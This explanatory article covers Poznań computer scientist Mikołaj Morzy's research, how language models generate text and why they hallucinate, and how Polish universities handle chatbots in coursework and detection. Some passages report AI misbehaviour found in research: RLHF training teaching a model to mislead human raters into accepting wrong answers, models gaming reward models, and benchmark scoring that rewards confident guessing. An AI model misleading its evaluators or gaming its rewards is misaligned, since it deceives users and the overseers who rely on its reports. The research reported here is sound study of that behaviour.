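# Mikołaj Morzy on ChatGPT and generative AI in the Polish media

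## Who Mikołaj Morzy is and where he has spoken about AI

Mikołaj Morzy is a Polish computer scientist and the dean of the Faculty of Computing and Telecommunications at Poznań University of Technology. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with written and spoken language, after many years of research on data mining and social networks. ChatGPT's technology belongs to this field, so Polish journalists have had good reason to seek out people like him since late 2022. His public statements on the subject are much harder to find than his scientific papers.

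Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in existing examples. *Zasady użycia generatywnej sztucznej inteligencji (GenAI) w pracach i badaniach naukowych* (Gucma, 2026) gives nearly the same definition in its rules for students and researchers at the navigation faculty of the maritime university in Szczecin. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT is a conversational service that OpenAI built on its language models and released to the public on 30 November 2022.

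Polish institutions began explaining ChatGPT to the public within weeks of its launch. On 23 December 2022, Maria Curie-Skłodowska University (UMCS) in Lublin published *Interview with ChatGPT*, which described the underlying model as one that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and its context as 2,048 tokens. Those figures belong to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model than the one that ran ChatGPT at its launch. The following summer, the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), the country's association of computing professionals, discussed ChatGPT in *Czatbot z siódmej klasy* ("The seventh-grade chatbot"), which described its release as the day everything changed for schools.

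### From databases to language

The bibliography page *Mikolaj Morzy* on the computer-science site CSAuthors lists at least 67 publications between 2002 and 2025. The earliest are about databases. Several papers from 2002 to 2005 deal with data mining, the search for regularities in large collections of records, such as goods that shoppers tend to buy together. Each search of a big database can take a long time, so these papers look at storing the results for the system to reuse in a later query or update when new records arrive. Others propose indexes, which let a database find records without reading every one.

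By the middle of that decade he was applying these methods to what people do online. Buyers on auction sites need some way to judge sellers they don't know, and between 2005 and 2009 he published a series of papers on how to compute a seller's reputation. *The Sound of Silence* (2006), for instance, is about deriving reputation from implicit feedback rather than the ratings users leave on purpose. A smaller group of papers from 2006 and 2007 is about predicting where a moving object will go next from the routes such objects often take.

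Morzy then turned to social networks, writing from 2010 to 2013 about communities on internet forums, networks of scientists, and using e-mail traffic to measure how important a person is in an organisation. His work later became more mathematical, and most of his papers from 2016 to 2018 are about measuring the complexity of networks or about rules for generating artificial networks that resemble real ones.

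Morzy's publications shift towards language from 2019, with a paper on a real-time system for understanding call-centre conversations at Avaya, a telecommunications company. That year and later, he also published papers on errors in speech recognition, the automatic conversion of spoken language into text. In 2022 he co-authored LEPISZCZE, a Polish-language benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests for comparing language software. His publications from 2023 include a collection of datasets in many languages for sentiment analysis, which means telling whether a text is favourable or hostile.

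Large language models do not appear in the titles of his papers until 2024, when they feature in two papers on fairly practical subjects, managing smart-city data platforms and identifying key terms in the eligibility rules for clinical trials. Two preprints from 2025 deal more with how machine learning works. One concerns methods for attributing a model's prediction to features of its input, and the other concerns the limits of neural networks at discovering cause and effect in data. ChatGPT does not appear in any title on the list.

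A reporter might also ask Morzy about misinformation. His papers from 2021 and 2023 cover ways to make medical experts more efficient at detecting false health claims, and another from 2021 is about how the first accounts a Twitter user follows affect which tweets about COVID-19 vaccines reach that user.

Counts of Morzy's papers vary by source. Falling Walls' *Mikołaj Morzy*, a short profile by the Berlin science organisation that listed him as an attendee in 2025, credits him with over 100. Rankless' *Mikołaj Morzy*, which draws on the open scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, lists only 31, with 135 citations. The counts probably differ because the sources cover different work. The CSAuthors count includes preprints and encyclopedia entries but is limited to computer science, while the main topics on the Rankless profile are complex networks, misinformation and the spread of opinions, and do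 not include his early database work. A reader who relied on Rankless alone would think he mainly studied online opinion and would miss his speech and language research, which bears most directly on ChatGPT.

Morzy's post also matters because a dean of his faculty has to decide what future programmers should learn while their tools are changing. The university created the faculty in 2020 by merging its Faculty of Computing with its Faculty of Electronics and Telecommunications, according to Poznan University of Technology's *The Faculty of Computing and Telecommunications*. It awards doctorates and runs degree programmes in computing, bioinformatics, and electronics and telecommunications, among others. Morzy can draw on his own published research when he discusses the failures of language software. His listed papers don't cover schools or jobs, so he would speak about those mainly as a teacher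 and the head of a faculty.

### The public record

About a dozen web queries and one query of news sites for Morzy's name found no interview, press article, broadcast or podcast from 2022 onward in which he discusses ChatGPT or generative AI. The search did not cover the archives of Radio Poznań, Gazeta Wyborcza, TVP3, TOK FM, Polityka or the Polish Press Agency, or the university's news pages. These are the most likely places to find a Poznań academic's media appearances, so the result is weak evidence that he has not discussed the subject in the media.

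His bibliography contains one text that seems to address Polish readers outside his field, though it is about online shopping, not chatbots. *Nie pozwól algorytmom rządzić Twoim koszykiem* ("Don't let algorithms rule your basket") is a 2024 preprint, known only by its title, which is the only Polish one on the list. The subtitle mentions recommender systems, the programs that suggest products to shoppers, "in the age of Omnibus", most likely the European Union's consumer-protection directive of that name.

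The clearest sign that Morzy has discussed AI in public is a panel at his own university, "How AI Is Changing Everything", which its organisers announced on the events site Meetup. They planned the evening in English, with the advertising agency VML as partner, and put a talk by Daniel Hulme on AI agents in business first on the programme. Hulme is the chief AI officer of the advertising group WPP and runs Satalia, an AI company that WPP bought in 2021. The panel's exact date is uncertain, but it came after that sale, which the announcement mentions.

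Morzy was then to join Hulme and Kacper Łodzikowski, the global head of AI at the education company Pearson and a lecturer at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. Anna Proch, an entrepreneur and investor, was the moderator. The organisers' topics were the future use of AI, social change, the job market, and education, including the development of professional skills.

The line-up included Morzy and two people with corporate posts in AI, and a dean's opinion would be most useful on the last two topics. The announcement doesn't summarise the discussion. The only argument it includes is from the abstract of Hulme's talk, where he argues that AI is very good at growth and at streamlining operations, but that companies must also use it to free the creativity of their staff. The announcement doesn't link Morzy to that view. His entry is a biography, which adds two interests to the fields already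 described: MLOps, the practice of running machine-learning systems reliably in everyday use, and AI that is "ethically and socially responsible".

Mikołaj Morzy can be confused with Tadeusz Morzy, another professor at Poznań University of Technology who also works on databases and data mining. *Tadeusz Morzy*, his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists new papers as late as 2026, including one on an index structure for queries about sequential patterns, a subject close to Mikołaj's work of 2002. A headline that quotes only "prof. Morzy" could refer to either man. Polish also declines surnames, so an article may print "Morzego" or "Morzym" instead of "Morzy". The research field is a better guide than the university, since speech and language processing suggests Mikołaj, while a recent paper on database indexes suggests Tadeusz.

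## How language models produce text and why they make things up

This section has no interview with Morzy to draw on. His closest account of how language software works and why it makes mistakes is his research on speech, which includes two papers about systems that do well on standard tests but badly on real conversations.

Other Polish computer scientists did explain the technology. Maria Ganzha, who helped start a new AI section at the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), describes in PTI's *Agora sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) how invitations to panels and lectures began to arrive after ChatGPT became popular. The discussions convinced her that knowledge of AI was very incomplete and that people understood the term in different ways, while some were already basing important decisions on its "advice".

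### One token at a time

Bosselut (2023) illustrated the basic loop in *ChatGPT & the Future of Generative AI*, a set of slides for a workshop at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. His example starts with "Antoine is giving a presentation at the". The model computes a probability for each word that could come next, a separate algorithm selects "Education", and the program adds that word to the text and repeats the process. The second pass produces "Workshop" and the third a full stop.

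ChatGPT does this with tokens instead of whole words. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five.

The model itself is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of parameters. *Questions and answers about ChatGPT and large language models* (2023) describes it as alternating between ordinary feed-forward layers and an attention mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter for the next word. At the end of the calculation every token in the vocabulary has a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

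p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The scores are invented for this example.

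| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 84% | 63% |
| Sydney | 2 | 11% | 23% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 4% | 14% |

At temperature 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, and 54.6 divided by 64.7 is 84%. At temperature 2 the program halves each score before taking the exponentials, which narrows the gaps between the tokens. The program doesn't look up the capital of Australia at any step. If it draws a token at random in these proportions, it will name the wrong city about one time in six at temperature 1 and more than one time in three at temperature 2.

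Lowering the temperature helps only where the right token already has the highest score, and it has a drawback in ordinary prose, where many continuations are reasonable and no token stands out. In his 2023 essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, Stephen Wolfram gave GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to". The top two candidates were "learn", at 4.5%, and "predict", at 3.5%. *Jak działa ChatGPT…* (2024), a Polish post that draws on the essay, includes a sample of machine text that repeats again and again that a man "was a member of the German Academy of Sciences". Small models tend to fall into such loops when the program always takes the top token.

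The scores come from training on texts that people wrote. The model receives these in batches of tens of thousands of words, as *Questions and answers about ChatGPT and large language models* explains, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make that batch a little more probable. The usual penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. With the scores above and a temperature of 1, the penalty is 0.17 if the text continues with "Canberra" and 2.17 if it continues with "Sydney". A web page that wrongly calls Sydney the capital therefore pushes Sydney's score up, just as a correct page pushes up Canberra's. Training produces accuracy only so far as people wrote accurate things often enough for the model to learn the pattern.

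### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves out

A model trained only to predict the next word continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. A March 2023 lecture at the SFI Academic IT Festival, a Polish student festival, was titled *Guessing the next word is pure gold*, but its abstract attributes ChatGPT's "spectacular success" to a further step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

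In RLHF, people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the language model tends to learn to produce odd text that the second model rates highly.

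Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out its working at length and then gives a result. The program checks the result, and training makes the token choices in successful attempts more probable.

After the later training, a language model still produces text one token at a time. But a token's high score is now less an estimate of what a person would have written next than a sign that the token belongs to the kind of answer that raters liked or checkers passed.

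The word "only" also suggests that the model doesn't represent anything beyond the next token, and there is direct evidence against that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found activity that corresponded to "rabbit", the word that would end it. When they suppressed this activity, the line ended with a different rhyme. This is a small case in one model, but it shows that a program can predict one token at a time and still prepare several words ahead.

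### Why false answers come out fluent

A hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. PTI's *O czym śnią mikroprocesory* (2026) illustrates this with an internet joke that attributes to Albert Einstein a warning not to believe everything you read online. The details don't fit together, but the famous name makes the quote sound true. The comparison shows how a hallucination affects its reader, but it explains the cause less well because, as PTI points out, somebody makes up such a joke on purpose.

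Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and colleagues gave a mathematical account of the cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). Their first argument connects writing with sorting. Imagine a list in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and a program that has to label each one. A language model can do this job if the program accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. A model that almost never generated errors would then be a good sorter as well. So where no sorter can do well, a model that fits its training text has to generate errors. Leaving out two correction terms, the result is:

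error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The first correction is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities match its training text well. If the best available sorter mislabels 10% of the list, the model will make errors at least 20% of the time.

Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person's name with a date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More computing power does not help, because the text contains too little information about those birthdays.

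Other errors arise because the model is badly suited to the task. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The right answer is 1. The model probably failed because it receives the word in chunks called tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

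This bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers could in principle train a chatbot to give that reply, so the first argument can't explain why finished products still guess.

The researchers' second argument is about how models are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. The researchers found that only one of ten widely used benchmarks gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

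They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and the same 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above t.

The usual practice of scoring models by accuracy alone can be misleading. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 52%. Accuracy alone would put the older model slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

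The marking argument is strongest for questions with one short answer. It is less clear how to apply it to a long report with hundreds of claims, some of them vague. The penalty also works only if the model's confidence is related to its accuracy.

Jan Kocoń, a computer scientist in Wrocław, was fairly hopeful about that last condition. In an interview for Wrocław University of Science and Technology's *From hallucinations to self-awareness of AI*, he argued that many people manage to sort truth from lies online, using some procedure they may find hard to put into words. If such a procedure exists, a model trained on thousands of reliable and unreliable answers may learn it too. With Teddy Ferdinan and Przemysław Kazienko, he has also worked on models that test their answers for hallucination to find gaps in their own knowledge, then learn what is missing. He called "awareness" a clumsy word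 for this, because it belongs to people.

Another remedy is to give the model documents to work from, through a web search or a company's own files. *Dlaczego LLMy nie mogą przestać kłamać?* ("Why can't LLMs stop lying?", 2025), a two-hour podcast episode from MIT Sloan Management Review Polska, starts from the premise that both methods lower the risk of hallucination but can't remove it. That is right, because the search may return a bad document, and the model can still misstate a good one. The episode's title is less accurate, because lying requires an intention to deceive and Kalai's two arguments explain hallucination without assuming one.

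### Persuasion and "konfabulacja"

Przemysław Biecek, who directs the Centre for Credible AI at the Warsaw University of Technology, focuses more on the person who reads the answer. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI expert warns chatbots are built to persuade* (2025) reports his interview with the Polish Press Agency, in which he warned that language models can "hack" human thinking and that their design makes answers appear correct. He connected this with the history of machine learning, where the overriding aim for decades has been to improve effectiveness.

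Training on ratings could produce this kind of "hack" without the model planning it. Raters can reward only what they notice, and a confident mistake is easy to miss. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, using answers from before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs.

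So Biecek's warning has experimental support, at least for training of that kind. It applies less when a program checks the result, because a persuasive but flawed proof fails the check. Much of the advice people want from a chatbot has no such check, so his concern about high-stakes fields is reasonable.

*Epic Fails* (2026), a column on Biecek's website, uses the word "konfabulacja" (confabulation) for what others call hallucination. It reports a readers' vote on the worst blunders, in which two AI cases came top. One involved Exdrog, a Polish company that had made the best offer, 15.5 million złoty, for a road-maintenance contract in Małopolska. The price looked abnormally low, so the company had to justify it, as is routine in public procurement. It turned to AI and submitted 280 pages citing numerous tax rulings, which the column labels "tax fiction". The other case involved the consulting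 firm Deloitte.

In psychiatry, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with something invented, without intending to deceive. The term fits the birthday example better than "hallucination" does, because a hallucination is a false perception and a chatbot asked for a tax ruling isn't perceiving anything. But "confabulation" can mislead, because it suggests that true answers come from memory and false ones from some other faculty, while a language model produces both through the same loop. The Exdrog pages probably looked much as pages about real rulings would have.

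### Good on the test, worse in conversation

Biecek objects to pursuing effectiveness alone, while Morzy's two papers cast doubt on whether the usual tests measure it properly. Both papers predate current systems and do not cover chatbots.

Piotr Szymański, Piotr Żelasko, Morzy and colleagues published *WER we are and WER we think we are* in 2020. WER stands for word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition:

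WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

If a caller says "I cannot pay the invoice today" and the software writes "I can pay the invoice today", one word in six is wrong, an error rate of 17%. A harmless mistake in one word would give the same rate. By 2020 the best published systems had error rates of about 2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and about 5% on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls. Morzy and his co-authors doubted that such figures were a good guide to performance on ordinary speech. They tested three commercial systems on a public benchmark of telephone calls and on their own collection of spontaneous real-life conversations, and found error rates significantly higher than the best reported results. Unlike people in conversation, people reading a book aloud do not interrupt each other or abandon sentences halfway.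 The paper ends with guidelines for building more realistic test sets.

The second paper, *Why Aren't We NER Yet?* (2023), by Szymański, Łukasz Augustyniak, Morzy and colleagues, studies how transcription errors combine with errors in named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding the names of people, companies, places and the like in a text. A call centre might use NER to pull a customer's name out of a transcript. The researchers classified these combinations of errors using three public datasets, which included telephone conversations and companies' earnings calls. They found that the labelling models "fail spectacularly" even when the transcript has no wrong words, because spoken language lacks the grammatical structure of written text. They also criticised the usual measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names that the model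 finds. A single F1 score cannot show whether a name was lost in transcription or missed by the labelling model.

Speech recognition has changed a good deal since the first of these papers. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and it made about half as many errors as a comparable LibriSpeech-trained system on a range of other recordings. That partly answers the complaint of 2020. But Whisper produces its transcript token by token, much as a chatbot does, and it can invent text in the same way. Allison Koenecke and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper* (2024), found that about 1% of the transcripts they tested contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. These are harder to notice than garbled words because they read well.

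Claims about what chatbots can't do have become outdated even faster. In March 2023, Science in Poland's *Does ChatGPT understand jokes, emotions, sarcasm?* answered the question in its title with "for now, not so much". Kocoń and colleagues in Wrocław had given ChatGPT more than 38,000 queries on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, aggression and spam. Their paper, *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*, found that it did about 25% worse on average than the best specialised systems. Kocoń thought this quite good for a program without special training in those tasks, which was a fair standard. The tests used an early version of ChatGPT, so the result can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

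## What generative AI changes in education and work

Morzy is not known to have said, in any article, interview or recording, how students should use chatbots, how universities should assess students, how to teach programming now, or which jobs will change or disappear. The organisers of the panel at his university described him as a teacher who promotes innovative thinking and problem-solving, but that could describe a lecturer who bans chatbots or one who encourages them. Other Polish academics and students have been more specific, mostly about education.

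### What a piece of coursework proves

Teachers mark a student's program or essay to find out what the student can do. To judge this from the work, they have to assume that someone without the skill would have had trouble producing good work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the students on a course can write a certain program unaided. Of these, 90% hand in a good program, as do 20% of the others, through luck or a friend's help. A teacher who sees a good program can then be 82% sure that the student has the skill, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. If a chatbot lets 80% of the others hand in a good program too, the figure drops to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. The teacher would have said 50% before opening the file, so a good program now provides almost no evidence of the student's skill.

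The program itself may be as good as ever, and that would satisfy a company that only wanted working software, but a university certifies the person. Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań (UAM) makes this point in its guidelines for students. It accepts that ChatGPT and similar systems can make teaching more efficient and attractive, but warns that students can also use them to get round checks on what they have learned.

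### How students use chatbots

For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Study Practices* (2026), Aleksander Cywiński, Wojciech Walat and colleagues collected 457 online questionnaires from students at Polish universities between 3 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. They recruited people they could reach through their own classes, student groups and social media. Students of the University of Szczecin were the largest group, and 68% of the sample studied social sciences. The researchers warn against applying the results to all Polish students.

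Many of the questions were open, so students named their tools instead of ticking a list. ChatGPT came up in 395 answers (86.4%), far ahead of Google's Gemini at 26.7% and Microsoft's Copilot at 6.1%. Only 20 people (4.4%) said they used no AI tools, and another 40 left the question blank. Some of those who abstained worried about losing the habit of independent thought or about false information, and a few objected to the energy and water that AI consumes.

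The figures aren't entirely consistent. The number of records is 414 instead of 457 in one passage on method, and a breakdown of ChatGPT use by field of study adds up to about 363 users, or 79% of 457. Either way, a teacher has to assume that most of a similar class uses a chatbot.

Money may matter more, because if paid versions produce better work, marks for coursework will partly depend on who can afford one. About 85% of the students did not pay for any AI tool, while 10.5% had a paid subscription and 2.4% had promotional access. Of the 57 science and engineering students, 19% paid, compared with 8% of the 211 in the humanities and social sciences. The share was highest in economics, management and law, at 25%, but that was only five of 20 students.

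The sample contains few students like those in Morzy's faculty. Politechnika Gdańska's *Badanie studentów Politechniki Gdańskiej* (2026) comes closer because it covers a technical university. On 12 and 13 March 2026, 163 students from eight faculties and the doctoral school anonymously answered four open questions. They typically used AI to summarize lectures, do initial research, translate texts, and write formal e-mails and boilerplate, the routine code that varies little between programs. They did critical thinking and creative work themselves, wrote their own first drafts, and made their own decisions about system architecture.

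One master's student of chemistry described dividing the work differently, doing important tasks alone and being more likely to use AI when a task seems to have no value. Students who follow this rule are especially likely to give beginners' exercises to AI. Writing a sorting routine looks pointless when every software library already has one, and its value to the student only becomes apparent later, when a larger program goes wrong and somebody has to find out why.

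### Bans, declarations and examinations

Some students will obey a ban on AI, but the ban doesn't help a teacher tell from a submitted file whether a student used it. If only the honest students comply, marks can even become less accurate, because a weaker but less scrupulous student now has the better tool. Cywiński, Walat and colleagues expect students to hide their use of AI where a university praises innovation in its official statements but relies on prohibitions, sanctions and distrust in daily teaching. They also point to research in which lecturers' attitudes affected students more than official strategies did.

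In the Gdańsk survey, 71.2% of students saw the teaching staff as divided, with some lecturers using AI in their classes and others forbidding it. One student had asked a lecturer how to solve a problem. The lecturer typed the question into ChatGPT and told her to follow the answer. She found it absurd that the same person would then grade the work.

UAM (AMU in English) requires students to describe and mark any use of content-generating systems in coursework and theses, and to examine the output critically. The guidelines are undated, but they mention "Bing AI", which Microsoft renamed Copilot in late 2023, so they are probably from that year. The university's English-language site has since announced recommendations on generative AI for the whole academic community, prepared by its Artificial Intelligence Team. No comparable rules from Poznań University of Technology have been found, so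 it is unclear whether Morzy's students work under stricter or looser ones.

The rector of the University of Wrocław, Robert Olkiewicz, also favours openness. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Wrocław/ Rektor UWr* (2026), he said at the opening of the academic year that using AI was not shameful but that hiding it deserved blame.

When a student truthfully declares that they used ChatGPT only to correct the language, the teacher can still give credit for the argument. But the teacher has only the student's word for it, and the students with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave things out. If lecturers mark down everyone who admits to using a chatbot, very few students will soon admit it. Cywiński, Walat and colleagues considered this possibility and asked students whether they were afraid to tell their lecturers, and why.

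The most common proposal in Gdańsk, especially among master's students, was to test understanding instead of the finished product, through oral exams and conversations when students hand in projects. A master's student from the faculty of electronics, telecommunications and informatics, the closest equivalent to Morzy's own faculty, wanted more one-on-one conversations to check that students understand their code. The same student thought universities should accept code from language models if the person submitting it knows exactly what each part does.

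Such a conversation can repair much of the damage in the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 85% of the students who have the skill pass it and only 15% of the others do. A good program followed by a good conversation now makes the teacher 86% sure of the student's skill, slightly more than the program alone did before chatbots. The calculation is:

(0.9 × 0.85) / (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.86

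It assumes that, within each group, doing well on the program doesn't affect the chance of doing well in the conversation.

An oral defence doesn't establish who wrote the program, since a student may have spent the previous evening studying a chatbot's code. For many courses, understanding the code that well would be good enough. Time is a more practical difficulty, since 15 minutes each for 120 students comes to 30 hours for a single project. Shy students and those working in a second language may also do worse than they should.

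Supervised exams need fewer hours of staff time and, because phones and laptops are kept out of the room, show what a student can do alone. A few of the Gdańsk students, mostly in chemistry and in applied physics and mathematics, thought such exams already solved the problem, and one remarked that cheating had always existed. But a two-hour exam can't show whether someone can design a large system, revise it after criticism and work with other people. It also doesn't test whether students can get useful work out of an AI system and notice when the result is wrong, a skill graduates are likely to need. A course could test the basics in a supervised exam and these other skills in an orally defended project in which students may use any tool.

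### Automatic detection and false accusations

Polish universities check theses with the Jednolity System Antyplagiatowy (JSA), a state anti-plagiarism system. In February 2024 the National Information Processing Institute, which runs JSA, added a function that looks for text written by AI. It relies on how regular, or predictable, the text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

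Here p is the probability of each token, and −ln p is the penalty that developers use in training. A passage would have a perplexity of 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 20 if every token had a probability of 0.05. Chatbots tend to choose probable tokens, so low perplexity counts as a sign of machine writing.

Predictable text is an unreliable sign of machine writing. People also write predictably, particularly in legal formulas or descriptions of standard laboratory methods, and a student can edit a chatbot's text or ask for a less regular style. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language examination. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as machine-written. The test did not measure JSA's error rate on Polish theses,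 but it shows that a detector can misclassify the writing of people with a limited vocabulary much more often.

In at least one published test, JSA's new function made the opposite error and missed AI-written text. For *Raport JSA* (2024), which the University of Szczecin hosts on its AI website, researchers used short prompts and a thesis topic to make ChatGPT write a 15-page text on machine learning in water biotechnology. JSA reported no use of AI and 0% similarity to other texts. The similarity result is unsurprising, because a similarity search looks for copied passages and a chatbot normally composes new ones. A single text can't show how often JSA misses AI writing, and both chatbots and detectors may have changed since.

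False accusations depend on how common machine-written theses are as well as on the quality of the detector. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 theses and a detector that flags 80% of those written by a chatbot and 5% of the rest. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of JSA.

| Theses written by a chatbot | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
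|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

In the middle row, more than a third of the accused students wrote their own work, even though the detector wrongly flags only 5% of honest students, because there are many more honest students than dishonest ones. The detector also misses 20 of the 100 machine-written theses.

A flag will do little harm if the supervisor treats it as a reason to talk to the student about the thesis. But supervisors who treat it as proof will punish innocent people, who will find it hard to defend themselves because a predictability score doesn't point to a copied source that anyone can check. The score also can't distinguish permitted from forbidden use. A student at UAM who declares that ChatGPT polished the language of a chapter has followed the rules, but the chapter may still look machine-written.

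### Tasks, jobs and first jobs

Much of the public argument about AI and work does not distinguish between the automation of tasks, the loss of jobs, and a fall in the hiring of beginners. The Gdańsk survey includes direct reports only of task automation. One master's student of electronics, telecommunications and informatics was delighted to finish in a day work that used to take several.

The effect on jobs depends on what the employer does with the saved time. Suppose new tools save a team of ten programmers a fifth of their working hours. If the amount of work stays the same, eight people can do it, and the company may dismiss two. If it has a long list of postponed projects, it may keep all ten and complete 25% more work. Or, instead of dismissing anyone, it may wait for two people to leave and not replace them. Unemployment among experienced programmers then doesn't rise, but two graduates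 who would have been hired are still looking for work.

Beginners have particular reason to worry about that last possibility, because students already hand AI the kind of boilerplate code that companies have traditionally given to new staff. But a beginner with good tools becomes useful sooner, and a company that stops training beginners will eventually run short of experienced people. Judging which effect is stronger requires figures on vacancies, starting salaries and graduate employment.

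Students surveyed in Gdańsk were already anxious, and those on first-degree courses were more likely to write about the labour market and whether there was any point in studying. One student of electronics, telecommunications and informatics feared that the field might no longer be needed by graduation, though the survey can't show whether that will happen. Master's students more often raised wider concerns, such as biased algorithms and companies that take no responsibility for the harm their chatbots do.

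Such fears could reduce the number of applicants to a faculty like Morzy's even if they turn out to be wrong, because young people may avoid computing simply because they have read that junior posts are scarce.
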